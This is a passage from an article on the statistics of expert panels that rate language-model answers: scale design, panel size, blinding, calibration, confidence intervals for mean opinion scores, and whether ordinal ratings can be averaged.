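| 5 | Extremely accurate | Fully answers the question, with nothing irrelevant | Flawlessly organized | Plain and patient-friendly |

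This works as long as an answer is equally good in every column. But language models tend to write clearly even when they are wrong, and the scale has no rule for an answer that is false but relevant, well organized and easy to read. One examiner might give it a 1, because a false answer is worthless to a patient. Another might weigh the four columns equally and give it (1 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 4. Their mean rating would be 2.5, close to the 3 meant for an adequate answer without much detail, even though the answer they read was false.

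Two examiners rated every response, and Puerto Nino and colleagues averaged their ratings. The examiners agreed well, with an ICC of 0.86, so a bundled scale can be reliable. But its scores are hard to interpret. Answers about risks and complications and answers about conservative treatment both averaged 3.5, the lowest of the eight topics. Yet both topics had a perfect F1 score, which measures how closely ChatGPT's information matched patient material from the European and American urology associations. Something other than a mismatch with that material must have lowered the ratings, perhaps jargon or poor organization, but a bundled score can't show which.

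The F1 score doesn't measure correctness either. The examiners sorted responses into four categories, and the formula omits the one for false responses. But true information lowered the score if it was missing from the associations' material. The paper also reports the quality ratings inconsistently. It gives a median of 4, but according to the discussion, 86% of the answers received a 5, which would make the median 5.

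Splitting the scale into its four columns would solve most of these problems, and the examiners would not have to fill in all four. Software can estimate reading level, and patients can judge whether a text is easy to follow. The specialists would then spend their time on truthfulness, which nobody else can rate.

### The number of points

Rogasch and colleagues chose a four-point scale because, with no middle value, it prevented neutral ratings and made the results easy to divide into acceptable and unacceptable. They reported that 92% of the responses were appropriate. That figure suits a hospital deciding whether patients should use a chatbot at all. But a physician who finds a response borderline must still rate it as acceptable or unacceptable, and a reader who sees only the 92% can't tell how many responses were borderline.

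Scales also differ in which end is best. On both four-point scales 1 is best, so a 2.0 in the scoliosis study is fairly good, while a 2.0 from Ericsson's panel would be poor. Instead of averaging, Rogasch and colleagues used the rating that most of the three physicians gave, or the middle one if all three differed.

Finer scales let experts record smaller differences. Kiuchi and colleagues' counseling experts could rate answers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, which gave them nine possible values. For its tests of video and sound, ITU (2021) discouraged adding levels to the scale but accepted it.

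Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale changes the ratings. They took 150 items, 25 from each of six standard test sets. The tasks included judging how similar two sentences were, how toxic a statement was, and how good a summary or a chatbot's reply was. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students worked through one scale at a time, in random order, with the items shuffled. The researchers then computed ICCs:

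| Scale | Mean of the 12 students (reliability) | Mean of the six models (reliability) | Agreement between the two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The students' and models' ratings agreed best on the 0–5 scale, though their means still differed by about 11% of the range, or a little over half a point. The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 was small and did not hold for every task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions and the most similar of the six tasks to an expert rating study, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. For sentence similarity, agreement was highest on 0–100.

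For expert panels, the students' own results matter more than their agreement with the models. The reliability of the students' ratings hardly changed across scales, which gives researchers little reason to abandon a short scale. But Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three scales, so a student could give a 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore compared ranges of numbers, which is different from comparing four labelled categories with five. The students were also not specialists in the subjects of the items.

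The study gives a better reason not to convert scores between scales by arithmetic. If a rater stretched the same judgment to fit each range, the ratings would match almost perfectly after rescaling. On MT-Bench, each language model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged only 0.740. Human experts may be more consistent, but someone who rates an answer 7 out of 10 would not necessarily rate it 3.5 out of 5.

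### Who counts as an expert

Researchers usually define expertise by years of practice, as in the Ericsson study, or by a professional qualification. Two of Rogasch and colleagues' physicians were board-certified and had more than ten years' experience with PET/CT, but the third was a resident with two years. The scoliosis panel had three attending surgeons and three senior residents. Of the 15 counseling experts, 11 had at least ten years' experience and eight had a Japanese psychologist's qualification. Most were recruited through networks of motivational interviewing practitioners, and they reported their own familiarity with the method.

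It can be reasonable for a panel to mix junior and senior doctors. Junior doctors often explain things to patients, and they may know better what patients ask. But a mean gives every rater the same weight, so if the residents were more easily satisfied than the attending surgeons, the score would depend on how many of each the researchers recruited. Publishing a separate average for each group would let readers check whether their ratings differed.

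Authors sometimes sit on their own panels. Kiuchi and colleagues' 15 experts included coauthors, although the first and last authors did not rate. Coauthors know the subject and are easy to recruit, but they also know what result the researchers hope for. One preregistered hypothesis was that the structured instructions would earn higher ratings. Hiding which version was which reduces the problem, and reporting the scores without the coauthors' ratings would show whether including them changed the results.

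### How many experts

Panels for video are much larger than most expert panels. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) requires at least 24 viewers in a controlled setting and 35 in an uncontrolled one, according to Fora Soft, and recommends 15 only for a study labelled as a pilot. ITU approved a new edition on July 29, 2026, but has so far released it only to members, so the public figures are still from 2023.

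The same two numbers appear in *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* (Pinson and colleagues, 2012). Six laboratories in four countries showed people the same clips, some in controlled rooms and others in public places such as a cafeteria or a hallway. The number of people affected the results more than anything else the researchers examined, including language, lighting and background noise. They recommended at least 24 people for tests with Absolute Category Rating, and found that tests in public places needed 35 to detect equally small differences.

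The ITU's guidance on sound sets a normal minimum of ten expert listeners or 20 non-experts. Babun and Oluş's ten anesthesiologists would just meet that minimum, but Ericsson's five experts, the six spine surgeons and the two prostate examiners would not.

None of these minimums comes from tests of written answers, where the right number depends heavily on how well the experts agree. If ρ is the ICC for a single rater, the reliability of the mean of k similar raters is

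R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

R runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in the panel's mean scores comes from real differences between the answers. With ρ = 0.5, four experts are enough for R = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. For the two prostate examiners, with ρ = 0.86, R is 1.72 / 1.86 = 0.92. For the six spine surgeons, with ρ = 0.04, R is 0.24 / 1.2 = 0.20, so most of the variation in their mean scores is noise.

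By the same formula, 96 surgeons with that level of agreement would be needed to reach 0.8. Even at the top of the confidence interval, where ρ is 0.10, 36 would be needed. Recruiting 96 spine surgeons to grade 20 short texts is impractical, so the researchers would do better to rewrite the scale or choose answers that differ more in quality. In the prostate study, two examiners were enough for a reliable mean, but two is not a safe number in general because two examiners are more likely than ten to share a mistaken belief.

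The formula also helps in interpreting other studies. Li and colleagues' 0.957 is for the mean of 12 students' ratings. Solving for ρ gives about 0.65 for one student, which is much less impressive but more relevant to a researcher with only one or two raters.

### Independent and blind ratings

The calculation assumes that the experts' ratings are independent, so they should rate without talking to each other. The spine surgeons each filled in an electronic form individually, and the authors did not try to reconcile their ratings. If experts discuss an answer first, a confident or senior colleague may sway the others, leaving the panel with fewer independent opinions than members. Discussion is more useful after the experts have rated, when one who has spotted a wrong dose can point it out. Researchers can then publish the ratings from before and after the discussion.

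Experts should also not know which model wrote an answer. The spine surgeons did know, although hiding the names would have taken little effort. Vu-Han and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons' expectations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have influenced the ratings in either direction.

The counseling study handled this better. Each expert received sets of three sessions with the same type of client, one from each version of the AI counselor, labeled Moon, Star and Sun. The questionnaire showed them in random order, so no version benefited from always coming first or last. But the study had a weakness, because each label stood for the same version in every set. The 15 experts completed 54 sets, an average of 3.6 each, so someone who had found Moon disappointing twice might have expected little of it the third time. New labels for every set would have prevented that.

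Even good labels can't make written answers fully anonymous. A model's answers may have a recognizable length, layout or turn of phrase, so an expert who uses chatbots at work may guess which one wrote an answer. Researchers can remove obvious signs, such as a sentence in which the chatbot names itself. They can also ask the experts at the end to guess the source of each answer, and if the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked.

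Kiuchi and colleagues gave out the sets in sequence, according to how much work each expert could take on, rather than at random, so the design is not balanced. But every set contained all three versions, so differences in the experts' severity do not distort the comparison between versions. Comparisons between types of client are less secure, because partly different experts rated each type.

### Training and calibration

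Training teaches experts how the procedure works. In calibration, they rate a few practice answers, compare their ratings and discuss the differences until they use the scale in much the same way. They then rate the real answers independently. Neither the scoliosis study nor the counseling study had a formal calibration session.

Kiuchi and colleagues deliberately left out rater training. They had adapted four of their five scales from a coding manual for motivational interviewing. In earlier studies, people had trained for 39 or 40 hours to use the manual, and agreement on some of the scales was still only fair. Kiuchi and colleagues argue that few researchers could assemble and train such a team for every new study. They wanted a general professional judgment instead, and used the mean of eight to ten separate opinions on each session as their standard of comparison, though they did not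 treat it as free of error.

This is a reasonable choice for counseling, where experienced people may value different things in a conversation. Calibration would have made the ratings more alike, but the mean would have reflected the researchers' reading of the scale more than the profession's opinion. The argument for skipping calibration is much weaker when the panel rates factual correctness. If the panel has not settled whether an outdated dose is a minor or a major error, its ratings will differ for reasons unrelated to medicine.

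Calibration can also show why raters disagree. Vu-Han and colleagues could not tell whether their surgeons had read the scale differently or held different views of what patients need. The surgeons could have rated half of the answers, met to agree on what "moderate clarification" means, and then rated the other half. A sharp rise in agreement would have suggested that the wording of the scale had caused the disagreement. If they had still disagreed, it would be more likely that spine surgeons have different ideas of a good answer, which rewording the labels would not change.

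## From ratings to a score and its error margin

The MOS of one answer estimates what specialists of that kind would think of that answer. The MOS of a model estimates how good its answers are in general, so it depends on which questions the researchers asked as well as which experts they recruited.

Soman and Ranjani H G computed both. In a balanced design like theirs, averaging the answer scores gives the same result as averaging all the ratings. The mean of GPT-4's four answer scores is 18.4 / 4 = 4.6, and the mean of its twenty ratings is 92 / 20 = 4.6. The results can differ if some ratings are missing. Suppose five experts all give one answer a 5, but only one expert rates a second answer and gives it a 2. The mean of the two answer scores is (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5, while the mean of all six ratings is 27 / 6 = 4.5. Averaging the answer scores gives both questions the same weight, which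 is probably what most readers expect of a model's score.

The mean of five whole-number ratings is always a multiple of 0.2, so a score of 4.3 from a panel of five would mean that an expert skipped the answer or gave it a half-point rating such as 4.5, or that the number is a misprint.

### Speech scores and video scores

Speech tests and video tests use similar rating scales, but engineers average the ratings differently. Margaret Pinson of the US government's Institute for Telecommunication Sciences explains why in a white paper, *Video MOS vs Speech MOS* (2025). In a speech test, perhaps 6 to 12 people rate each recording, and engineers average the ratings of all the recordings that went through the same system. In a video test, typically 15 or 24 people rate each clip, and engineers average each clip's ratings separately.

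Speech engineers can pool their recordings because different talkers and sentences get similar scores under the same conditions. Video scores vary much more from scene to scene. A compression method that works well for a newsreader at a desk may blur a football match.

Pooling narrows the confidence interval by adding more ratings, but Pinson passes on an objection from Greg Cermak, a former Verizon researcher, that the ratings of a clip only tell us about that clip. To learn about all possible videos, engineers need more clips, not more ratings of the same ones. Thirteen data sets from one repeated experiment, which tested how well a formula for audiovisual quality matched people's scores, illustrate this. The correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, depending largely on chance, when the experiment used only one or two scenes, but varied little with five to ten.

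Questions to a language model are more like video clips than like the telephone engineers' test sentences, because a model may answer well about the layers of the 5G spectrum but badly about modem steering. GPT-3.5's scores in the Ericsson study ranged from 2.6 to 3.4, and the gap between GPT-4 and Bard ranged from zero to 1.2 points. Researchers should therefore publish a score for each answer, as Soman and Ranjani H G did, and ask many questions if they want to describe the model. A chatbot that answers only one kind of question, such as when a shop is open, is closer to the speech tests, because its questions differ mainly in wording.

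### More experts or more questions

A formula shows how much each kind of sampling adds to the error. It comes from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that treats the raters and the tasks in a test as two samples. For a balanced design, the variance of a model's average is

σ²_r / n_r + σ²_q / n_q + σ²_rq / (n_r × n_q).

The symbols mean:

- n_r: the number of experts (r stands for rater)
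- n_q: the number of questions
- σ²_r: the variance between experts, which is large if some are much more severe than others
- σ²_q: the variance between questions, which is large if the model answers some much better than others
- σ²_rq: the variance that remains, which comes from individual experts' opinions of particular answers and from chance

The square root of the whole sum is the standard error of the average. Researchers can estimate the three variances by running an analysis of variance on the individual ratings.

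Suppose that σ²_r is 0.10, σ²_q is 0.30 and σ²_rq is 0.60. (These values are invented, but plausible for a five-point scale.) For a study the size of Ericsson's, the variance is 0.10/5 + 0.30/4 + 0.60/20 = 0.125, and its square root is 0.35. Here are some larger studies with the same variances:

| Experts | Questions | Ratings per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.28 |
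| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 0.17 |

Using ten times as many experts reduces the standard error by only a fifth, while using ten times as many questions halves it. With four questions, the middle term of the formula is 0.30/4 = 0.075 for a panel of any size, so the standard error cannot fall below √0.075 ≈ 0.27.

For a fixed number of ratings, the last term of the formula stays the same, and the sum of the other two is smallest when they are equal. With these variances, that means about three times as many questions as experts. Five experts with 40 questions give almost as small an error margin as eight with 25, and recruiting five is easier, although each has more to read.

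A common mistake is to treat the 200 ratings as 200 independent observations. A single rating in this example has a total variance of 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1, so this mistake gives a standard error of √(1/200) = 0.07 for all three of the larger studies. For the study with 50 experts and four questions, the correct value is four times as large.

Essay exams have a similar structure, with examiners as the raters and essay prompts as the questions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyzes one such exam. One human examiner needed at least four prompts of each type to reach the target reliability, whereas two examiners needed only two of each. Both plans take four ratings per student for each type, so adding examiners and adding prompts were about equally useful in this exam.

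It is better to add raters when the raters differ more than the things they rate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an extreme example. The raters were language models with various instructions and answer formats, which used conversations to judge how depressed people were. The choice of rater affected the scores more than the choice of patient. Human experts with well-labelled scales should differ less, but the spine surgeons' very low agreement suggests that experts sometimes differ a lot.

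Whether to add items or ratings per item also depends on the measure. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding items helped more than adding ratings when the measure was the number of items on which one model beat another, because another rating seldom changed the winner. More ratings per item helped when the measure used the size of each difference, and the results suggested that as many as 100 raters per item could make a test more sensitive. Few researchers could find 100 specialists, so expert studies will usually have to gain precision by adding items.

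The variance formula also works for the difference between two models' scores. For each question, researchers subtract each expert's rating of the second model from the same expert's rating of the first, and use these differences in place of the ratings. Any severity an expert applies equally to both models cancels out, so σ²_r measures only how much the experts differ in their preference for one model over the other.

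### An interval for one answer

The usual confidence interval for the mean of a few ratings is

mean ± t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings, n is their number, and t is a multiplier from a statistical table. For a 95% interval, t is 1.96 in a very large sample but 2.78 with five ratings, because five ratings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If researchers repeated the study with many random panels, about 95% of the intervals should contain the mean that all such experts would give.

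Two panels that both arrive at a MOS of 4.2 can have very different intervals:

- Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 0.45. The margin is 2.78 × 0.45 / √5 = 0.56, so the interval runs from 3.6 to 4.8.
- Ratings of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.79. The margin is 2.78 × 1.79 / √5 = 2.2, so the interval runs from 2.0 to 6.4.

The second interval extends well past 5, the top of the scale. Even the first covers more than a quarter of the scale, although the experts almost agreed. Several answers in the Ericsson table have a MOS of 4.2, but the published averages don't show which of these intervals is closer to the actual interval for each answer.

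Five ratings are few for judging a single text. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a paper on machine translation, cites earlier work which concluded that a translation needs at least 15 ratings from non-experts recruited online before its average correlates well with the true score. Fewer ratings may be enough if experts rate more consistently.

### Intervals that stay on the scale

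The usual formula can produce an upper limit of 6.4 because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution with no ends. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*, looked for better methods for small panels. They point out that cutting the interval off at 5 is incorrect.

One recommendation is to treat each rating as a count. A rating of 1 is zero steps up the scale and a rating of 5 is four steps up, so each expert can give up to four steps and five experts can give up to 20. A MOS of 4.2 means the five experts gave 16 of the 20. Statisticians have several ways to compute an interval for a proportion such as 16/20, and the recommended ones all stay between 0 and 1. One of them, the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from 0.563 to 0.943 here. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 converts this to 3.3 to 4.8 on the rating scale.

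This method also gives a sensible result when all the experts agree, as they did on GPT-4's answer about network architectures. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 20 steps out of 20 runs from 4.3 to 5, while the usual interval has zero width.

Hoßfeld and colleagues tested the methods on simulated ratings whose true mean they knew. When the ratings varied about as much as the step-counting method assumes, the usual interval contained the true mean 93% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time for the worst of the 101 true means they tried. About 9% of the usual intervals extended past an end of the scale. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true mean 97% of the time on average and at least 93% of the time for every true mean, without being wider on average. When the simulated raters used only 2, 3 and 4, it was wider than necessary, at 0.87 points against 0.51.

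This method calculates the interval from only the mean and the number of ratings. Both panels with a MOS of 4.2 therefore get the same interval, although one includes an expert who gave the answer a 1. If the ratings vary more than the method assumes, the interval is too narrow.

Researchers can check this with a number called the SOS parameter (SOS stands for the standard deviation of opinion scores). It compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance possible for the same mean. Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison*, give the formula for a five-point scale as

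v = a × (5 − m) × (m − 1),

where m is the MOS, v is the variance of the ratings and a is the SOS parameter. They fit one value of a to all the samples in an experiment, but the calculation is easier to follow for one answer. With a MOS of 4.2, (5 − m) × (m − 1) is 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56. The ratings 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.16 (dividing by five), so a is 0.16 / 2.56 = 0.06. The ratings 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a variance of 2.56, so a is 1, the highest value possible.

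The step-counting method assumes an a of 0.25 on a five-point scale. Hoßfeld and colleagues accept the usual interval when a is below 0.1, and advise researchers to check the results and the test design when a is above 0.25. They consider such values very rare in tests of sound and video, and often a sign of a hidden problem. In expert ratings of factual answers, a high value may just mean that one expert noticed an error.

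Another method, the bootstrap, uses only the ratings themselves. A computer draws five ratings at random from the five that the experts gave, and may draw the same one several times. It averages them, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The simplest version gives the following intervals:

| Ratings | Usual (t) interval | Clopper-Pearson | Bootstrap |
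|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 to 4.8 | 3.3 to 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.6 |
| 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.0 to 6.4 | 3.3 to 4.8 | 2.6 to 5.0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 to 5.0 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 5.0 to 5.0 |

The bootstrap interval stays within the scale and differs between the first two panels. But it is often too narrow when there are only a few ratings, because it can't account for ratings that nobody on the panel gave. In the first row, it excludes every value below 4 because none of the five experts gave a 3. In Hoßfeld and colleagues' simulations, a more refined version did no better than the usual interval, with coverage of 93% on average and 52% in the worst case. For a single answer with five ratings, it is probably best to print all five.

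### Comparing two models

Most readers of the Ericsson table want to know whether one model is better than another. Since every model answered the same four questions, we can subtract the scores question by question and compute an interval from the four differences:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 minus Bard | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
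| GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |

For GPT-4 and Bard, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.53. With four differences, t is 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 0.53 / √4 = 0.84. The interval includes zero, so GPT-4's lead over Bard could be due to the choice of questions. Its lead over GPT-3.5 is too large for that to be likely.

The same calculation for the other four pairs splits the models into two groups. GPT-4 and Bard each lead GPT-3.5 and the LLaMA-based model by more than the margin of error, but neither group has a clear winner. The table therefore supports ranking one group above the other, but not the full ranking of four models that its bottom row implies.

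A few more questions might have established a difference between GPT-4 and Bard. If the average lead and the standard deviation had stayed the same, seven questions would have been enough for the error margin to exclude zero.

These intervals treat the panel as fixed and the questions as a sample, so they estimate how the result might change if the same five experts rated answers to other questions of the same kind. If those experts liked GPT-4's style more than other telecom engineers would, all four differences would be too high and the intervals would not reflect it. We would need the 80 individual ratings to account for a change of experts as well.

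The four questions are also not a random sample, because Soman and Ranjani H G chose them. Two are about frequency bands, so a model that does well on that subject has an advantage on both. The intervals are best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Resampling whole experts

When each expert rates many answers, a bootstrap should resample experts rather than single ratings. Peskoff and Stewart (2023) did this in *Credible Without Credit*, their study of ChatGPT and the web-search chatbot YouChat. They recruited ten experts from their personal networks, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dance. Each expert wrote five common and five niche questions about their own field, giving 100 questions and, with two chatbots, 200 answers. The experts rated the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence, conciseness, accuracy and sourcing, and compared them with Wikipedia.

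In what Peskoff and Stewart call an expert-blocked bootstrap, the computer draws ten experts at random, with repeats allowed. If it draws the toxicologist twice, all of the toxicologist's ratings count twice. It then averages all the drawn ratings and repeats the process. This keeps each expert's ratings together, which matters because a severe expert's ratings are all lower.

Suppose ten experts each rate ten answers from one chatbot. The experts' typical ratings have a variance of 0.36, and each expert's ratings vary around their typical rating with a variance of 1. The standard error of the overall mean is √(0.36/10 + 1/100) = 0.21. Treating the 100 ratings as independent would give √(1.36/100) = 0.12, making the interval only a little over half as wide as it should be.

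Each of Peskoff and Stewart's experts rated only answers to their own questions. One expert rated all the opera answers, so any low scores there could come from a severe expert, hard questions or a chatbot with little knowledge of opera. The expert-blocked interval for the overall average is still reasonable, because each draw takes an expert and their field together. But the data aren't enough to rank the fields, because no later correction for severity could separate the expert's effect on the scores from the field's.

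The accuracy ratings suggest that this was a real problem. The opera expert asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American. ChatGPT said no, but added that she was born in New York, and received a 1. YouChat said yes and received only a 2. The linguist, however, gave a 5 to an answer that was suitably vague about a disputed point. Peskoff and Stewart concluded from the comments that the experts had quite different standards of accuracy, and urged caution in interpreting the averages. They could have measured how much the standards differed if two experts in each field had rated the same answers.

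*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) develops a bootstrap that models the differences between raters, and tests it on large collections of ratings of harmful text and chatbot safety. With raters taken into account, the gaps between systems looked less significant, and confirming them took more ratings. The method only works if the data show which person gave each rating, and public data sets often leave out this information. Expert studies could easily include it by giving each expert a number.

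### The smallest difference that people notice

With enough questions and experts, even a lead of 0.05 points would be statistically significant, but people might not notice it. Researchers have studied when people notice differences in quality for images and video.

In *Interpreting MOS scores, when can users see a difference?* (Katsigiannis, Scovell and colleagues, 2018), 91 people in the United States, Britain and Belgium compared 210 pairs of photographs, choosing the higher-quality photograph in each pair. Each pair showed the same scene taken with different cameras. The photographs already had mean opinion scores (MOS) from an earlier online study, and the scores within a pair differed by 0.25 to 0.95 points. The researchers fitted a curve relating the gap in MOS to the share of people who chose the higher-scoring photograph.

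Two photographs' scores had to differ by about 0.47 for 75% of people to choose the higher-scoring one. That percentage is halfway between guessing (50%) and complete agreement (100%). The estimates of this difference from the three laboratories ranged from 0.44 to 0.51.

The threshold is an average over many kinds of photographs. In one pair with a gap of 0.40, only 16% of people preferred the higher-scoring photograph, and Katsigiannis and colleagues suspect that the original scores were wrong. In another pair, the gap was smaller, at 0.31, but 89 of the 91 participants chose the higher-scoring photograph because the other had obvious color and focus problems.

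The threshold depends on the task. *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* (Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues, 2026) used videos compressed just enough for a quarter of viewers to notice a change from the original. Twenty people rated these videos on a scale where 5 meant the damage was imperceptible and 4 meant it was perceptible but not annoying. If three quarters of them gave a 5 and the rest a 4, the MOS would be 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. The actual average was 4.79, only about 0.2 below the original.

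When Zhu and colleagues tested the videos one at a time, the difference from the original was significant for only about 11% of them. A panel of 20 can therefore miss a difference that some viewers see. They also found that the threshold can't be calculated from the MOS, because a video with a MOS of 4.7 might be at this first threshold or at the next one, where a quarter of viewers notice a further loss of quality.

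Panels of the size common in expert studies can detect only much larger gaps. In *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, Pinson analysed about 90 sets of ratings on the standard five-point scale, most of them for video. She calculated how far apart two clips' scores had to be for 95% of pairs with that gap to differ significantly. The gap was about 0.5 with 24 people in the most carefully designed tests, and between 1.0 and 1.4 with nine people. Ericsson's panel had only five people, so a gap of 0.2 between two answers they rated is very weak evidence that one is better. A model's average score over many questions can be more precise, but Pinson's figures do not cover such averages.

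Pinson also simulated one person comparing two similar video systems using a single clip. A formal test with 24 people confirmed only 36% of that person's choices and found the chosen system significantly worse in about 12% of them. An engineer who picks a chatbot after reading one answer from each candidate is making a similar comparison, but the error rate for text could be higher or lower.

There seems to be no comparable threshold for written answers. GPT-4's half-point lead over Bard is close to the threshold for photographs only by coincidence, since the two scales are unrelated. Researchers could measure a threshold for text in much the same way, by showing readers pairs of answers with known scores and asking which is better.

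The question would have to be which answer is better, not whether the two differ, because any two answers in different words are noticeably different. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) makes the same distinction for images. A noisy photograph and a blurred one look different, but viewers may find them equally far from perfect. The guide therefore uses the term "just-objectionable difference" for differences in quality.

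Even a well-measured threshold would suit clarity and usefulness better than correctness, because a wrong dose matters however few readers notice it.

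## Whether the steps of the scale are equal enough to average

Averaging ratings assumes that every step on the scale is equally large, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. An error margin doesn't test this assumption, because it shows only how much the average might change with other experts or questions.

Suppose five experts rate one answer from each of two models:

| | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
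| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 |

Model B has the higher MOS. But if only the order of the points is certain, we could just as well give them the values 0, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5. Model A then has a mean of 4.5 and model B has (4 × 5 + 0) / 5 = 4.0, so the ranking reverses even though no expert has changed a rating. The new values make a very bad answer much worse than a poor one and an excellent answer only slightly better than a good one, which someone choosing a chatbot for medical advice might well agree with.

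### When the spacing makes no difference

Some rankings survive any change of values that keeps the order. Let v₁ to v₅ be the values of the five points, and let S₂ be the share of ratings that are 2 or higher, S₃ the share that are 3 or higher, and so on. Then

mean = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)S₂ + (v₃ − v₂)S₃ + (v₄ − v₃)S₄ + (v₅ − v₄)S₅.

Every rating equals v₁, the value of the lowest point, plus the sizes of the steps between that point and the rating. A model's mean is therefore v₁ plus the sum, over all steps, of the step's size times the share of the model's ratings above that step. If one model's share is at least as high as the other's at every step, its mean can't be lower, whatever the sizes of the steps. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance.

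Neither model in the example dominates. All of A's ratings are 4 or higher, compared with 80% of B's, but 80% of B's ratings are 5 and none of A's are. By the formula, B leads only if the step from 4 to 5 is more than a quarter of the distance from 1 to 4. With equal steps it is a third of that distance, so a fairly small departure from equal steps is enough to put A ahead.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages. In one invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, but 30 Marines and only 20 students answer "always". The Marines would have the higher average only if the step from 4 to 5 were almost ten times as large as each of the others. Schnuerch and colleagues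 still consider the comparison of averages misleading, because more Marines than students are at both ends of the scale. They also developed a statistical test for dominance, since a small sample can show dominance by chance.

In the Ericsson study, GPT-4's answers on network architectures (five 5s) and mid-band 5G (four 5s and a 4) would score at least as high as every other model's answers to the same questions, however the steps of the scale were spaced. No other answer to the mid-band question averaged 5, so none had more than four 5s. For the other two questions, we would need the individual ratings to tell whether the same is true.

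*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applies a more general form of dominance to language models. It compares human writing with text from five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing a model's next word. The comparison uses one computed measure of quality and two sets of human ratings, which are treated as purely ordinal. One strategy ranks above another only if it does at least as well on average under every scoring that fits the data's order and the differences in the computed measure. None of the five strategies ranked above the human text. The drawback of this strict rule is that it leaves some pairs unranked.

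### How people space the labels

Researchers have measured how far apart people place the labels of the Absolute Category Rating (ACR) scale. Saupe and Del Pin (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Influences on Perceptual Image and Video Quality Assessment*, reprint results from an older study in which Americans and Italians marked the position of each label, in their own language, on a line 7.1 inches long:

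| Label | US position | Step up | Italian position | Step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1.1 | | 1.5 | |
| Poor | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Fair | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Good | 4.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Excellent | 6.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Both groups saw little difference between Bad and Poor, and a large one between Poor and Fair. If we use these positions as values, model B from the first example averages 5.42 in both countries. Model A averages 4.9 with the American positions and 5.5 with the Italian ones, so B scores higher in the United States and A scores higher in Italy. A's lead of 0.08 in Italy is tiny compared with how much individual Italians differed in placing the labels.

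*Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (1986) covered Rome and five areas of the United States. It concluded that such scales are only ordinal, and recommended other scales for measuring distances between samples. *The Validity of CCIR Quality Indicators Along a Graphical Scale* (1996) found that the steps between Dutch labels were also unequal and called averaging "highly questionable".

Placing words on a line is a different task from rating samples, so Del Pin and Amirshahi (2022), in *Subjective Quality Evaluation*, studied ACR ratings from three experiments on image quality. They fitted one statistical model with equal steps and another that allowed the steps to vary. The flexible model predicted the ratings better, by about five standard errors. The equal-step model predicted too many 3s and 5s and too few 2s and 4s.

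*On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests* reports that listeners in three tests used their scales almost linearly, even though earlier research had found the labels unevenly spaced. The paper suggests that the listeners may have ignored the labels. In tests with more than 120 listeners, Balyka and Zielinski found that an uneven mix of good and bad samples distorted the scale more than the labels did.

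The listeners marked their ratings on a continuous line, where equal distances are visible, so the results may not carry over to a form with five boxes. The results may apply better to a form like Ericsson's, which explained only its two ends, because the experts who used it had little except the numbers to guide them. Experts can't sensibly ignore labels that describe the faults in an answer, such as those on Rogasch and colleagues' scale for ChatGPT's responses about PET/CT. On that scale, the step to "potentially harmful" is surely larger than the step from meeting the department's standards to having minor faults.

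### Medians and the robustness reply

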